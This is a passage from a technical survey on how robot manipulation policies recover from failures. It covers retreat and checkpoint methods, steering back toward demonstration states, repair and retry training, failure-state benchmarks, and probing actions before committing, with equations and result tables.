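Failed recoveries, not missed alarms, limited these results. Across 30,000 LIBERO runs with Backtrack, only 29 failed without triggering a retreat. Failing runs give a monitor more time to raise an alarm, but on average the first alarm came within the first quarter of the time limit. On the Long suite, SmolVLA retreated in 43% of runs and still failed in 32%.

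### When a retreat does harm

One setting made π0.5 significantly worse. With a threshold of 0.90 and adaptive retreats of 50 to 150 steps, its success rate on the Long suite fell from 94.7% to 92.8%. With the same threshold and fixed retreats of 50 steps, it rose to 95.6%. Landeg and Tambe suggest that long retreats use up too much of the available time when alarms are frequent, though they did not test this separately.

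False alarms become more common as the threshold falls. Landeg and Tambe tested π0.5's head on 2,772 recorded runs, of which 135 had failed. At a threshold of 0.99, it flagged 80% of the failures (about 108) and 2.0% of the successes (about 53). At 0.90, it flagged 96% of the failures (about 130) and 6.1% of the successes (about 161), so more than half of the runs flagged at 0.90 would have succeeded without a retreat.

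The best threshold also depends on the policy and the length of the retreat. For π0-FAST, a threshold of 0.90 added 7.1 points with retreats of 25 to 100 steps, the most of the four thresholds tested. With retreats of 50 to 150 steps and a different stopping threshold, it added 0.8 points, the least of the four.

A simple equation shows why false alarms matter most for good policies. Let S be the share of runs that succeed without a retreat and F the share that fail. If retreating recovers a fraction c of the failures and disrupts a fraction b of the successes, then

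change in success = cF − bS.

Suppose retreats recover 30% of failures and turn 5% of successes into failures. For a policy that succeeds 61% of the time, the success rate changes by 0.30 × 39 − 0.05 × 61 = 8.65 percentage points. For one that succeeds 99.2% of the time, it changes by 0.30 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 99.2 = −4.72 points. The table applies the same assumptions to four success rates from the LIBERO tests.

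| Success without retreats | Change if c = 30% and b = 5% | Largest b that does no net harm if c = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 61.0% (SmolVLA, Long) | +8.65 points | 19.2% |
| 85.3% (π0-FAST, Long) | +0.14 points | 5.2% |
| 94.7% (π0.5, Long) | −3.15 points | 1.7% |
| 99.2% (π0.5, Object) | −4.72 points | 0.24% |

Because c and b can differ between policies and tasks, these are not predictions, but the equation helps interpret the results. In π0.5's worst setting, its success rate fell 1.92 percentage points from 94.72%, so the retreats must have disrupted at least 2.0% of successes. If they also recovered 30% of failures, they disrupted 3.7% of successes.

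The equation also gives every failure the same weight. An engineer might accept more unfinished trips to the shelf in exchange for fewer crushed cartons, even if the overall success rate fell.

### Where to stop on the way back

Landeg and Tambe did not test Backtrack on a physical robot. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, used a similar retreat on a four-legged robot that navigates by camera. They retrained the navigation policy on its original data so that its internal features could be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. When an input triggers an alarm, their method identifies the part of the image responsible. If that part is on one side, the robot turns the other way. Otherwise, it replays its recent actions in reverse. If repeated attempts fail, it stops and asks for help.

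In 20 trials where a moving obstacle suddenly appeared at close range, the robot detected and recovered from the problem in 85%, compared with 55% when it chose among the same manoeuvres at random. When clutter trapped it near a way out, it escaped in 75% of trials, compared with 55%. In some failures, the method highlighted the wrong part of the image, and the robot turned back into the trap.

Where the retreat ends can matter even more. *Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) sends a robot back to a checkpoint, a state it recently passed that also resembles a good moment in the demonstrations. A vision-language model picks these moments, such as just after a secure grasp, from videos in advance. While the robot works, the method compares the policy's current features with those of each checkpoint to identify the one the robot passed most recently. If successive plans suddenly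 disagree, the robot returns its arms to that checkpoint, discards the old plan and starts again.

The researchers tested this on a real two-armed robot in six tasks, such as putting a hammer in a drawer. In one set of trials, a person interfered with every run until a step failed, for example by moving an object or reopening a drawer.

| Response to an alarm | Success without interference | Success with interference |
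|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Rewind until the alarm clears | 66.7% | 20.8% |
| Return to a checkpoint | 80.0% | 76.7% |

Rewinding until the alarm cleared barely helped because, Zheng and colleagues explain, it leaves the robot on the path that led to the failure. The policy may still be unable to succeed from there, even though the alarm has cleared. Backtrack's adaptive retreats also stop when a warning score falls, but they last at least 25 or 50 steps and must bring the score well below the level that triggered the alarm.

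### Climbing back towards the demonstrations

A robot can also look for familiar states that it has not visited during the current run. To do this, it needs a way to measure familiarity and a way to find an action that increases it.

In *Back to the Manifold*, Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022) measure familiarity by how densely the demonstrations cover the gripper's current position. They first train an encoder E that turns a camera image s into a point E(s) in a three-dimensional space. When the gripper moves by a, the point should move by the same amount, to E(s) + a. A second network estimates how often the demonstrations passed through each point, given where the objects were at the start and whether the gripper is open.

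The recovery action follows the gradient of this density, the direction in which it rises fastest. Because movements in the encoded space match movements of the gripper, the robot can use the gradient directly as a command. It blends this command with the policy's own:

action = w × policy action + (1 − w) × recovery action,

where w is near 1 in familiar places and near 0 in unfamiliar ones. If w is 0.2, the recovery action makes up 80% of the blend.

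A density gradient nearly vanishes far from the data, so a robot that has strayed far gets only a weak correction. For example, if the training positions form a single bell-shaped cluster with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the gradient is about 200 times weaker at 20 centimetres from the centre than at 10 centimetres.

*Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning* (Gao, Li and Figueroa, 2024) keeps the direction of the gradient but inverts its magnitude, so the correction grows with distance from the demonstrations. It also measures how familiar the object's position is, rather than the gripper's. Software estimates the object's position and orientation and places several virtual points on it. A statistical model of where these points lay in the demonstrations then gives the direction in which to move the object.

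Another policy, trained on the same demonstrations, predicts the arm actions needed to move the object that way. It learns all movements relative to the object, so it can reuse a demonstrated grasp or push in parts of the table the demonstrations didn't cover. Once the object is in a familiar position, the original policy takes over.

This turns "going back" into a forward action. In the storeroom, the robot would push or lift the carton to a place where the policy can handle it, which could break the glass inside.

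Sun and Song's Latent Policy Barrier measures familiarity inside the policy. The policy's own encoder compresses the current image into a code z, and the method finds the most similar code from the demonstrations, z_near. The unfamiliarity score is

δ(z) = ‖z − z_near‖²,

the squared distance between the two. If δ exceeds a threshold, the method uses a world model to predict the code that a proposed action would lead to. It then adjusts the action to bring the predicted code closer to the demonstrations. The underlying policy is a diffusion policy, and the method makes its adjustments during the last few stages of noise removal. The policy's weights stay frozen.

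The world model learns from demonstrations and from other runs of the policy, including failures. It can therefore learn what happens off the expert's path without teaching the policy to imitate those failures.

| Test | Policy alone | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Reichlin and colleagues: pick up a cylinder and drop it into another | 25% | 55% |
| The same task, after someone displaced the gripper | 10% | 70% |
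| Push the cylinder to a target | 20% | 25% |
| Gao and colleagues: push a T-shaped block from an unfamiliar area (simulated) | 10% | 93% |
| Put a square part on a peg from an unfamiliar area (simulated) | 0% | 80% |
| Place a bottle from an unfamiliar area on a plate | 0% | 70% |
| Sun and Song: hand an object from one arm to another (simulated) | 68% | 85% |
| Hang a tool on a frame (simulated) | 27% | 39% |
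| Thread a belt around two pulleys | 55% | 75% |

All three methods can help, but the tests covered much less than a robot could encounter in an unfamiliar room. Reichlin and colleagues trained their encoder on recordings of the arm moving around the same workspace, and it remains valid only while the surroundings stay the same. Their density also depends on the first image of the run, so it does not account for an object that moves later. Gao and colleagues' method needs a model of each relevant object and does not handle soft or jointed objects. The tests only put familiar objects in new positions.

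Sun and Song's cup experiment had a similar advantage, because the world model's training data included 80 runs that started in deliberately unfamiliar poses. The method also needs the policy's demonstrations, which an engineer may not have for a downloaded VLA, and it corrects only small, short-term deviations. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026) found which states a robot reaches when it dodges people, and adapts the method to this setting by training the world model on those states.

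### Familiar does not mean recoverable

How well these methods work depends heavily on how they measure similarity. In the simulated hand-over task, Sun and Song's method succeeded in 85% of runs with the policy's own encoder, 79% with a general-purpose image encoder, and 68% with an encoder trained to reconstruct images. With the last encoder, the method did no better than the policy alone.

A strong preference for familiar states can also stop the robot from making progress. When Sun and Song set the threshold too low, the robot sometimes stalled, for instance while inserting a hook into its base. The correction kept it near the demonstrations but did not move it towards the goal.

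Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Familiar Future*, compare several targets for recovery. They use a frozen VLA that generates an image of the near future and then the actions to reach it. Before the robot moves, the VLA generates a series of these images covering the whole task. After a disturbance, a separate network selects one of them as the new target, which may come from an earlier, the current or a later stage of the task.

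In simulation, the researchers shifted the gripper, moved an object, or laid an object on its side. The VLA alone completed 56.3% of the tasks. Aiming for images from the robot's actual past raised this to 62.3%, and aiming for imagined images raised it to 74.0%. The 74.0% figure depends on knowing exactly when the disturbance happened, and success was 64.4% when the method had to detect it.

The network that picks the target was trained on trials showing which images led to success. It did better than a rule that picked the image most similar to the current view, so similarity alone is a poor guide to where the robot should go. *See, Plan, Rewind* (Dai, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA that rewinds to earlier milestones when progress stalls. In the same tests, that VLA succeeded in 50.6% of tasks, only 2.3 percentage points more than the model it builds on.

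### Reversing the motion without reversing the world

Retracing assumes that the robot can reverse its motion. Even in simulation, Backtrack only returns the arm close to its earlier position. On MetaWorld, Landeg and Tambe compared it with having the simulator instantly restore the arm's exact earlier position, which a real robot could not do. Backtrack raised success by 2.8 points, and instant restoration by 5.7. The difference could come from the inexact return, the time spent retreating, or changes in the scene during the retreat.

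Neither version restores objects the robot has disturbed. If an arm pushes a carton forward and then retraces its path, the carton stays where it is, unless the arm catches it on the way back and moves it again. A wheeled robot may be unable to climb back up a ledge, and if its wheels slip, its record of achieved motion will be wrong.

The earlier state must also still be safe. Zheng and colleagues' robot moves directly to its checkpoint because nothing stood in the way in their tests. For cluttered spaces, they suggest retracing the path or using a motion planner. But retracing is safe only if the path is still clear, and someone may have stepped into the aisle behind the storeroom robot. In *Uni-LaViRA* (2026), a navigating robot stores earlier decision points on a map and plans a new route back that avoids obstacles seen since.

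Even when the path back is clear, the checkpoint may no longer match the scene. If the robot has dropped a part, returning its arm to the carrying position does not put the part back in its gripper. Zheng and colleagues' method can choose an earlier checkpoint if the scene looks more like that one, but it does not directly check the scene before the robot returns, which they leave to future work. Shin and colleagues' tests excluded irreversible changes, such as damage or an object leaving the workspace.

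### Will the second attempt be different?

Going back helps only if the next attempt can end differently. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 93.6% of the time. But if the policy always mistakes a carton for open floor and drives into it, retrying only causes more collisions.

Landeg and Tambe list three reasons why a retry might differ from the previous attempt: the arm returns to a slightly different place, the scene has changed, or the policy randomly samples another action. Their experiments do not show how much each contributes. Only the first two apply to a deterministic policy without memory.

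In one set of real-robot trials, failures did look largely random. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded in placing an object in 8 of 13 attempts made directly after a failure, and in 28 of 47 attempts overall, about 60% both times. But with only 13 retries, the true success rate after a failure could plausibly be from 36% to 82%.

Other tasks require the robot to remember what went wrong. In a test from *MemBodied* (2026), a robot had to find the correct orientation for batteries by trying them and checking a meter. Once the meter returned to rest, the camera image no longer showed which orientation the robot had tried. After a failed attempt, a policy without memory eventually completed the task in 8 of 20 runs, while a policy with memory did so in 20 of 23. *LEAF* (2026) found a similar difference for AI agents that control robots. Of 57 tasks that the agents had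 failed, they solved 14 within three attempts when each retry started without memory, and 36 when they kept a full record.

Backtrack gives the frozen policy no such record, so after a retreat the policy may receive nearly the same image as before and choose the same action. *Uni-LaViRA* therefore also passes on evidence of the failure when the robot chooses again. *FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) adapts the policy itself, which means the policy is no longer frozen. It steers the policy away from actions that have failed and adds small random changes to encourage new ones. This raised success over a standard diffusion policy by an average of 17.6% in simulation and 11.7% on real robots.

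In Landeg and Tambe's tests, π0.5's average success rate varied by only 0.6 points across limits of one to five retreats per run, too little to tell which limit was best. Once Backtrack reaches its limit, the policy continues without further retreats until time runs out, even if the head still predicts failure.

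## Repair: restoring the scene and learning from mistakes

After a retreat like Backtrack's, a cup that the arm knocked over is still on its side, so the frozen policy resumes in a scene that may not be in its demonstrations. The robot needs a repair, an action that restores the surroundings, such as standing the cup back up.

*FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates failures that need a repair from those that don't by distinguishing the robot's pose from the arrangement of the objects. If the gripper closes on air and the cup still stands where it was, only the robot's pose is unusual for this stage of the task, and the robot can retry. If the cup has fallen over, the task policy cannot succeed from any pose, so the robot must first reset the cup. The paper calls the first kind of error in-distribution and the second out-of-distribution, although an unusual pose is also unlike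 the training data.

### Why successful demonstrations teach neither skill

When every demonstration succeeds, the arm's pose reliably indicates how far the task has progressed. If the task is to place a cup on a saucer, for example, the gripper is over the saucer only when it is holding the cup. A network can therefore learn to infer the stage of the task from the arm instead of the objects. After a missed grasp, such a policy may move the empty gripper to the saucer and open it, much like the arm in *FocusVLA* that had dropped its object.

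Successful demonstrations don't show how to reset a scene after a mistake, such as what to do about a fallen cup. Software that cuts up and recombines these demonstrations only produces more successes. Large data sets also contain few recoveries. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, examined 1% of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found that the robot returned to an earlier, familiar state after a mistake in only 3.68% of the episodes.

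### Perturbing, bridging and resetting

To teach retries, Zhao and colleagues generate 500 demonstrations per task from ten human ones.

1. They cut the human demonstrations into steps, such as grasping a mug and placing it, and adapt each step to new object positions.
2. Before the first step and between later steps, they insert a random arm movement of up to 50 centimetres and 45 degrees.
3. They add a bridge, which moves the arm directly from the random pose to the start of the next step.
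4. They train the policy on the bridge and the steps after it, but not on the random movement.

The same arrangement of objects now appears with many different arm poses, so the policy can no longer rely on the pose to track the task's progress. The bridges don't plan around obstacles, so some of the generated demonstrations fail, and larger random movements cause more failures.

Learning to reset a scene requires examples of broken scenes. The researchers ran the retrained policy for hundreds of episodes and gave the videos to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision-language model. Gemini classified each failure as a retry or a reset, named the object to restore and marked the time. The simulator could then recreate that moment. People demonstrated 20 repairs for each object, and the researchers again expanded these to 500. Each reset skill has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that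 the robot can swap in. During a task, a vision-language model watches for failures that need a reset, swaps in the right adapter, checks the result and returns control to the task policy.

Across nine simulated tasks with 50 trials each, FLARE succeeded in 84.0% of trials, compared with 72.2% for π0.5, the VLA it builds on. The researchers also tested FLARE's components separately on the coffee-making and assembly tasks. The table shows the results, averaged over the four versions of these tasks.

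| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 60.5% |
| Reset skills only | 65.5% |
| Retry training only | 70.0% |
| Both | 73.5% |
| Both, with a person choosing the reset | 80.5% |

Most of the gain came from retry training. Adding the reset skills to it produced only seven more successes in 200 trials, which could easily be chance. One reason for the small improvement may be that the resets often failed. The robot restored a coffee machine's lid in 84% of attempts and a T-shaped block in 88%, but a coffee pod in only 24% and a U-shaped block in 20%. To restore a fallen pod, the robot often had to grasp it, turn it and stand it upright, which was difficult with its gripper.

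On a real arm, FLARE raised successes from 25 to 30 out of 40 when stacking three blocks, and from 18 to 22 out of 40 when inserting a U-shaped block. With so few trials, both improvements could be due to chance.

### Learning from human corrections

FLARE generates its unusual poses at random, but training data can also come from a policy's own mistakes. The earlier DAgger method used these mistakes, but labelling every situation the policy reaches is awkward for a person steering a robot. HG-DAgger, a later version, has the operator take over only when the robot is going wrong. Hu, Wu and colleagues found that operators then mostly continue towards the goal from wherever the robot is. In their simulated task, the data collected this way contained only a tenth to a third as much recovery as forward correction.

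The RaC method has two rules for operators. The first is that an operator who takes over must bring the robot back to a familiar state and then complete the current step. The second is that the episode ends there, because any later steps would begin from a situation the policy had not reached by itself.

The method assumes that backing out is easier to learn than finishing from an awkward position. A robot can start hanging a shirt with the shirt and hanger in many different arrangements, but it succeeds only if the hanger ends up inside the collar. Returning to a good starting arrangement takes less precision, so the policy should need fewer examples to learn it. Once the robot has returned to one, it can try the difficult step again.

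With five hours of training data, a RaC policy hung a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, reached 75.0% on a similar task with about 89 hours of demonstrations. The setups differed, so this comparison is rough. In a direct comparison on the shirt task, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as collecting more full demonstrations.

Policies that made more recoveries per successful run also had higher success rates. However, these were usually the later policies, which had more training data of every kind, so the correlation does not show that the recoveries caused the improvement.

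In FLARE's terms, RaC seems to teach mostly retries. Its on-screen guide shows operators where to return by marking the usual positions of the grippers, but not of the objects. The evaluators also ended a trial at the first failure they considered irrecoverable.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

Human corrections have limits as training data. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence point out that taking over disrupts the robot's work, that operators vary in quality, and that corrections cannot improve subtle aspects of performance such as speed. They therefore combine corrections with reinforcement learning in their method, Recap.

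1. The robot attempts a task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct it.
2. A value network learns to predict, from the camera images and the instruction, how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts count as very long ones.
3. The VLA trains on all the data, with a text label on each action that marks it as better or worse than a threshold. Human corrections always get the positive label.
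4. When the robot works, the researchers give the VLA the positive label, so that it produces the better kind of action.

The label depends on the advantage of an action, which measures how much better things went than the value network expected:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(after N steps) − V(now).

Each step has a reward of −1, so V is minus the expected number of remaining steps. Suppose the network predicts 100 remaining steps, giving V = −100. If it predicts 60 after the next 20 steps, the advantage is −20 − 60 + 100 = 20. If the robot instead drops a cup during those 20 steps and the prediction rises to 150, the advantage is −20 − 150 + 100 = −70. With a threshold of zero, the VLA would learn the earlier actions as good examples and the drop as a bad one. Plain imitation would either copy the drop or discard it.

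Amin and colleagues tested the resulting model on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. Using Recap to train the model on the robot's attempts more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

Another experiment targeted a single mistake. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time. This is strong evidence that practice can remove a known failure. But the shirt, the starting position and the mistake were the same in training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show what the robot would do after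 a failure it had never practised.

Recap also needs people to label outcomes and reset the scene after each attempt. It relies mainly on randomness in the policy and on human corrections to find new solutions. If a policy never happens to set a fallen cup upright, and no operator shows it how, it has no success to learn from. *ExToken*, a later paper, looks for more structured ways for VLAs to explore during reinforcement learning.

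### Adding repairs to a frozen policy

Recap and RaC change the policy's weights. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCoVLA*, keep the VLA frozen and train small additional policies for particular failures. Each one reads the VLA's internal features and adds a correction to its action:

executed action = VLA action + β × correction,

where β is 1 during a recovery and 0 otherwise.

The VLA first runs in simulation, and a vision-language model sorts its failures into types, such as a can dropped near the bin. For each type, the vision-language model selects relevant rewards from a fixed list, such as rewards for progress in grasping or placing an object. Ordinary software then combines these rewards and adds gates that keep each one off until its turn.

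The reward for placing an object depends on the progress score

φ = 1 − (current distance to the target) / (distance when recovery began).

If a can starts 40 centimetres from the bin and moves to 30 centimetres away, φ rises from 0 to 0.25. The robot earns 0.25 if it is holding the can and nothing if it isn't. Without this gate, it could earn the reward by nudging the can along the table. The gates raised the average success rate in simulation from 48.3% to 66.7%. The frozen VLA alone succeeded in 36.7% of trials.

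Without further training, the complete system succeeded in 61.7% of 60 trials on a physical robot. While the robot works, the vision-language model examines five camera images taken 15 seconds apart and activates a correction only if it recognises a failure type from the simulation. This is fast enough to deal with a can lying on the floor, but too slow to stop one from rolling off a table.

The team also replaced some of the objects with unfamiliar ones.

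| Change | VLA alone | With ReCoVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato instead of pumpkin | 0% | 50% |
| Taller drinks can | 30% | 70% |
| Tape instead of cable | 0% | 40% |
| Average | 10.0% | 53.3% |

These results show that a correction learned for one object can work on another, but not that the system can handle a new kind of failure. An unfamiliar object can still fall or end up in the wrong dish in a familiar way. If the failure type is not in the catalogue, the system activates no correction and the VLA carries on. To add a type, engineers must reproduce it in simulation and train another policy.

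### Predicting which repair will help

ReCoVLA links each failure type to one correction, whereas *ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the predicted outcomes of several options before the robot acts. At each decision, the robot can continue with the frozen policy's plan, move its camera and get a new plan from the policy, or use a conventional motion planner to grasp the object where it now lies. A world model predicts the scene 64 control steps ahead for each option, and another network scores how far the task would have progressed. The robot takes the option with the highest score, so it needs no separate failure detector or alarm threshold.

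To train these networks, the researchers ran every available option from the same starting states and recorded the results. They then tested ForkCast on five simulated tasks, either hiding the target behind a thin pillar or shifting it by 4 centimetres. The table's last column averages the results for the two disturbances.

| Method | No disturbance | Object shifted | Object hidden | Average when disturbed |
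|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 53.3% | 10.0% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Fixed camera repair | 36.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| Fixed regrasp | 70.0% | 33.3% | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| ForkCast | 76.7% | 33.3% | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| Best option by trial in the simulator | 83.3% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

Neither fixed repair worked well for both disturbances, which supports choosing between them. With only 60 disturbed trials per method, however, ForkCast's lead over the fixed regrasp could be chance. Trying every option in the simulator and keeping the one that made the most progress (last row) was only 1.7 percentage points better than ForkCast. More accurate predictions would therefore help little unless the robot also had better repairs to choose from or a better measure of progress.

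ForkCast also improved two other VLAs without retraining its own networks, and it raised success in all four settings of a real-robot test after training on 360 real examples. Each decision takes about 1.4 seconds to compute, not counting camera movement. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot add new manipulation skills. Neither of ForkCast's two repairs would stand a fallen cup upright, so in FLARE's terms they are closer to retries than resets.

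### Starting policies from failure states

Most tests of robot policies begin with a tidy scene, so they reveal little about recovery. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts policies from 2,178 failure scenes, collected from runs of six kinds of policy and sorted into four levels by what the robot must do. The table gives the highest success rate among six policies at each level.

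| What the robot must do | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the failed action | 40.8% | 56.4% | 56.9% | 39.4% |
| Adapt the action to a small change | 13.2% | 41.9% | 41.8% | 20.6% |
| Restore the object it is handling | 14.2% | 35.2% | 8.9% | 17.6% |
| Restore something else that blocks the task | 12.4% | 12.2% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

The last two levels require a repair, and even the best policies rarely managed one. Policies recovered more often when they committed to shorter runs of actions before looking again. Showing them an image of the original scene also helped, perhaps because they could compare it with the current scene. Averaged over the four task sets, the image raised recovery for OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, from 23.0% to 26.8%.

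*RoboRecover* contains 2,000 such scenes, half of them from LIBERO tasks. On the LIBERO tasks, the UnifoLM policy succeeded in 98.83% of trials from normal starts but only 48.00% from failure states. π0.5 did slightly worse from normal starts, at 94.17%, but better from failure states, at 64.40%, so choosing between the two by their normal-start scores would favor the policy that recovers less often.

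The recovery rates are higher than in *LIBERO-RECOVER* partly because the two benchmarks select scenes differently. *RoboRecover* kept only scenes from which four reference policies recovered in 10% to 90% of their combined attempts, which removed the hardest cases. In 127 of the 200 LIBERO test scenes, the deviation began when the researchers added random noise to the arm's commands. Therefore, neither benchmark's percentages estimate how often a deployed robot would recover.

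In another comparison, policies attempted to recover from their own failures and from those of other policies. On RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, they recovered from their own failures in 15% to 20% of attempts, while the best alternative policy succeeded in 58% to 70%. The gap is partly due to selection, because annotators chose moments after which the original policy had kept failing. Still, a robot with the same body and a different policy could repair many of these scenes.

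*RoboRecover* used this to build a correction module for π0.5. It trained a separate controller on other policies' successful recoveries and let it take over for 30 steps before returning control to π0.5. This raised the recovery rate from 64.4% to 71.2%, or to 75.5% when a monitor chose when the controller took over. Starting π0.5 from 30 steps before the failure point raised the rate to 74.0%, but this relied on the simulator to return both the arm and the objects to their earlier positions.

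### Separate modules or broader training

Researchers disagree about whether recovery should be a separate module or part of the policy. Hu, Huang and colleagues argue for a module because recovery demonstrations are expensive to collect and further training can make a VLA lose what it had learned. A module can also work with a policy that engineers cannot retrain, and some modules improve ordinary runs too. Shin and colleagues raised a frozen VLA's success rate on the standard LIBERO tasks from 91.3% to 93.7% by steering it towards imagined images of the task. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) reports that success on LIBERO tasks rose from 70.9% to 80.2% when the policy was given recovery prompts and a learned network that checks progress.

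Hu, Wu and colleagues instead treat recovery as another skill to learn from demonstrations, without adding components or changing the training method. Amin and colleagues consider reinforcement learning perhaps the most direct route to VLAs good enough for real use. If a policy has practised recovering from enough failures, a separate module may have little left to correct. FLARE somewhat supports this view, since retry training alone produced most of FLARE's improvement.

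The evidence from *LIBERO-RECOVER* is less encouraging for broader training. Liu and colleagues added 3,184 human recovery demonstrations to the training data of two VLAs. Average recovery rose from 17.8% to 21.2% for the first and from 23.0% to 25.4% for the second. On ordinary runs, where the policies had to recover from their own mistakes, success went from 86.5% to 87.2% for the first and from 97.1% to 96.6% for the second. The second policy had little room to improve, but the first still failed in 12.8% of runs. Liu and colleagues suggest that a policy may also need to learn to notice its own failures. A larger or more varied set of recovery demonstrations might also have helped more.

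Both approaches currently depend on examples of the failures they are meant to fix. ReCoVLA needs a catalogue of these failures, and Recap needs attempts in which the robot gets the task right. The dispute is about how to handle failures nobody recorded. Broader training can handle them only if skills such as standing up a cup carry over to new situations. The modular approach relies on a general vision-language model to recognise the failure and find a suitable repair among the skills the robot already has.

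To test this directly, researchers would remove one kind of failure, such as fallen objects, from all the training data and from the module's catalogue. They would then compare the original policy and a more broadly trained one, each with and without the module, using the same robot time and human help to develop each approach. They would test the robots both in scenes that start with fallen objects and in ordinary runs where objects fall along the way. They would repeat the comparison after adding more and more other kinds of failure to the training data.

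Broader data would be enough if the broadly trained policy handled fallen objects nearly as well as familiar failures and the module no longer improved it. If the policy's success rate stayed low without the module but rose with it, the module would be worth keeping. If neither broader data nor the module helped, the robot would need a person for each new kind of failure. Detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40% with 80% probability would take about 80 trials per method, more than the 60 that ReCoVLA and ForkCast used.

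The test should also count damage. *RoboRecover* excluded scenes with irreversible damage from its collected failures, and ForkCast mostly measures progress by how close an object is to its goal. By that measure, a carton of broken glass on the right shelf would score as well as an intact one.

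## Probing before committing

Neither retreat nor repair can help once the robot in the storeroom has crushed a carton of glass. Before pushing the carton aside, the robot could nudge it lightly and measure how strongly it resists. This nudge is a probe, which is a small action, meant to be reversible, that a robot takes to learn something before committing to a larger one.

A probe must be small compared with the action it prepares for. A nudge shifts the carton a few centimetres, while clearing the aisle might mean pushing it several metres. The probe must also be reversible, so that the robot is still in a recoverable state regardless of the result. Finally, it must be informative, meaning that a light carton and a heavy one produce different measurements.

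Looking again from another angle is a small, reversible action, but no camera angle shows how much a closed carton weighs. Attempting the task is informative, but it is a larger action and may be irreversible. For example, a robot that pushes the carton with full force will learn whether it is too heavy, but may strain its arm or break the contents first.

How reversible a probe needs to be depends on the task. *I Won't Know Until I Try* (Yuan and Holladay, 2026) describes a robot that tests a pen by drawing a line on paper, a drawer by pulling its handle, and an object by pushing it to see whether it moves. The ink mark is permanent, but that does no harm because nobody needs the paper. A push can cause more trouble because it may leave the object somewhere the robot did not expect. The robot therefore observes the scene again after each test, drops the planned steps that no longer work,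 and plans new steps only to fill the gaps. It completed 152 of 160 simulated trials, compared with 145 when it replanned completely after every surprise, and it usually finished sooner.

### Guarded motion, dual control and interactive perception

The simplest way to keep a probe small is a guarded motion, in which the robot moves slowly in one direction and stops when the measured force reaches a limit or it has travelled a set distance. Speed matters because the robot takes time to react. Suppose a surface pushes back with 10 newtons for every millimetre the arm presses into it, and the arm stops 0.02 seconds after contact. At 3 centimetres per second, the arm travels 0.6 millimetres past the point of contact and presses with 6 newtons. At 25 centimetres per second, it presses with 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram load.

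Control engineers have studied the reasons for probing since Feldbaum coined the term dual control in 1960–1961. As *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains, adaptive control uses only past observations, while dual control also accounts for future ones. A dual controller may therefore choose an action that is slightly worse for the task because of the information it will provide.

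Suppose a command u moves the carton by b × u, where b is unknown. If u is zero, the carton stays where it is whatever the value of b, so the robot learns nothing about b by waiting. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) concentrates on this kind of unknown because it can be learned only by acting. If the robot measures movement with an error of 1 millimetre, a command of 10 millimetres gives b to within 0.1, and a command of 50 millimetres gives it to within 0.02. The larger command gives a better estimate but could also do more damage.

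According to *Sequential learning and control* (2023), dual control methods laid the foundation for balancing exploration with caution. The exact solution is usually too hard to compute, and one practical alternative is to probe first, then design the controller from the resulting data. Rantzer derives an exact solution for one class of systems, in which the controller adds random variation to its commands until it has enough data. Random variation is reasonable if every small command is harmless, but a robot next to a carton of glass needs to choose its probes more carefully.

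In research on robot vision and touch, interactive perception means acting in order to perceive. *Interactive Perception* (Bohg, Hausman and colleagues, 2016) lists two benefits. Contact creates a signal that would not otherwise exist, and a robot that knows how its actions usually affect its sensors can interpret that signal better. For example, a force of 12 newtons means little by itself, but it helps the robot estimate an object's weight if the robot knows how fast it was pushing and on what floor.

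### Expected information gain

A robot with several possible probes needs a way to compare them. The usual measure is expected information gain, the average amount by which a probe reduces the robot's uncertainty:

IG(a) = H(b) − Σₒ P(o | a) H(bₒ).

Here a is the probe, b is the robot's current belief, o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is its probability given the probe, and bₒ is the belief the robot would hold after observing o. H is entropy, which equals −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ for possibilities with probabilities pᵢ.

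If the carton is equally likely to be light or heavy, H(b) is 1 bit. Suppose the result of a nudge is correct 90% of the time. Whatever the result, the robot will then be 90% sure and its remaining entropy will be 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. If the robot were already 90% sure that the carton was light, the same nudge would have an expected gain of only 0.21 bits. Another photograph of the closed carton would have a gain of zero in both cases.

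*BayesContact* (Kamireddypalli, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to decide where a robot should touch a board before inserting a peg into a hole. The robot keeps many hypotheses about the position and rotation of the hole. For each possible touch, a physics simulator predicts what the robot would feel under each hypothesis, and the method calculates how much entropy would remain. The robot then carries out the touch that would leave the least entropy, using a guarded motion, and updates its hypotheses.

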